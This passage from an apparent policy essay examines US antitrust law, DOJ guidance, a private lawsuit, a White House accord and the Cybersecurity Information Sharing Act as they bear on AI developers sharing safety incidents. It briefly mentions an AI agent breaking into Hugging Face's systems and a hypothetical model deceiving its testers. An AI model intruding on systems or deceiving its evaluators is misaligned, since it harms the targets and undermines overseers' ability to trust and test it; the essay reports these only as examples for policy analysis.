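The Justice Department was more open to a discussion. On 17 September, Stanley Woodward, its third-ranking official and the head of its antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026) quotes him as adding, "That meeting hasn't been requested." He also said the administration was considering an update to cybersecurity guidance. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal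 regulators for a broad exemption. Both accounts can be true, because Woodward spoke only for his own department and only about the period up to that day.

In the 2014 guidance he mentioned, the Justice Department and the FTC explained that properly designed exchanges of technical threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq considers the guidance a useful model for sharing information about flaws and attacks, but it doesn't settle whether developers may discuss capabilities or release dates.

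More general guidance is missing. According to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*, a critical commentary from mid-2026, the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation among competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) confirmed in July that the agencies were still revising the guidelines, which dated from 2000.

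The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts in November whether AI developers needed an exemption. Most said no, but many would welcome guidance, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One pointed out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several recommended a business review letter, in which companies describe a specific plan and the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge it. This would suit an incident centre well, because the centre could submit its charter and report form before collecting anything.

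A letter would not stop other people from suing. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs rely largely on the executives' public statements of 12 September. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a binding deal, but even a weak lawsuit can lead a company's lawyers to cancel the next meeting.

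The White House Accord of 29 September committed six developers to regular meetings on safety standards. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes the accord as something like a soft antitrust waiver that could also serve as a threat. Trump had earlier threatened developers with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down, and the FTC opened an investigation into several of the signatories. The accord can't change the Sherman Act or bind a judge in a private lawsuit. In practice, it leaves the administration free to tolerate the cooperation it likes and punish the rest, and no host's charter can prevent that.

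### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives rivals much firmer protection. It shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the federal government. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes the dispute over its renewal.

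The Act covers technical information such as a software vulnerability, an attacker's method or a way to stop it. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's records of the intrusion would have fitted that description well, even though the attacker was an AI agent. OpenAI could also have shared details of the flaw in the proxy software. The Act would have protected the sharing but not excused the break-in, so Hugging Face could still have sued over the damage. A report that a model had deceived its testers, without attacking any computer, would fit the description much less well.

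Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat information, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI. But he would like Congress to add newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model to copy its abilities. Developers have already begun cooperating against these attacks. In April, a Justice Department official declined to comment on that cooperation but said the department was monitoring such collaborations, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

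The Act originally expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through short extensions, the current one ending on 11 December 2026. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include a ban on government pressure to restrict online speech. The House has passed a defence bill whose section 1706 would extend the Act through 2035 and add definitions for AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

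On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a single bill that would fund the government and might also carry the defence legislation. The next day, Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that negotiators were still working on the text. A week before the deadline, it was uncertain whether section 1706 would survive or whether Congress would pass another short extension.

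Daniel has seen little change in how much existing groups share under the temporary extensions. But he suspects the uncertainty has discouraged new organisations from starting, and an AI incident centre would be a new organisation.
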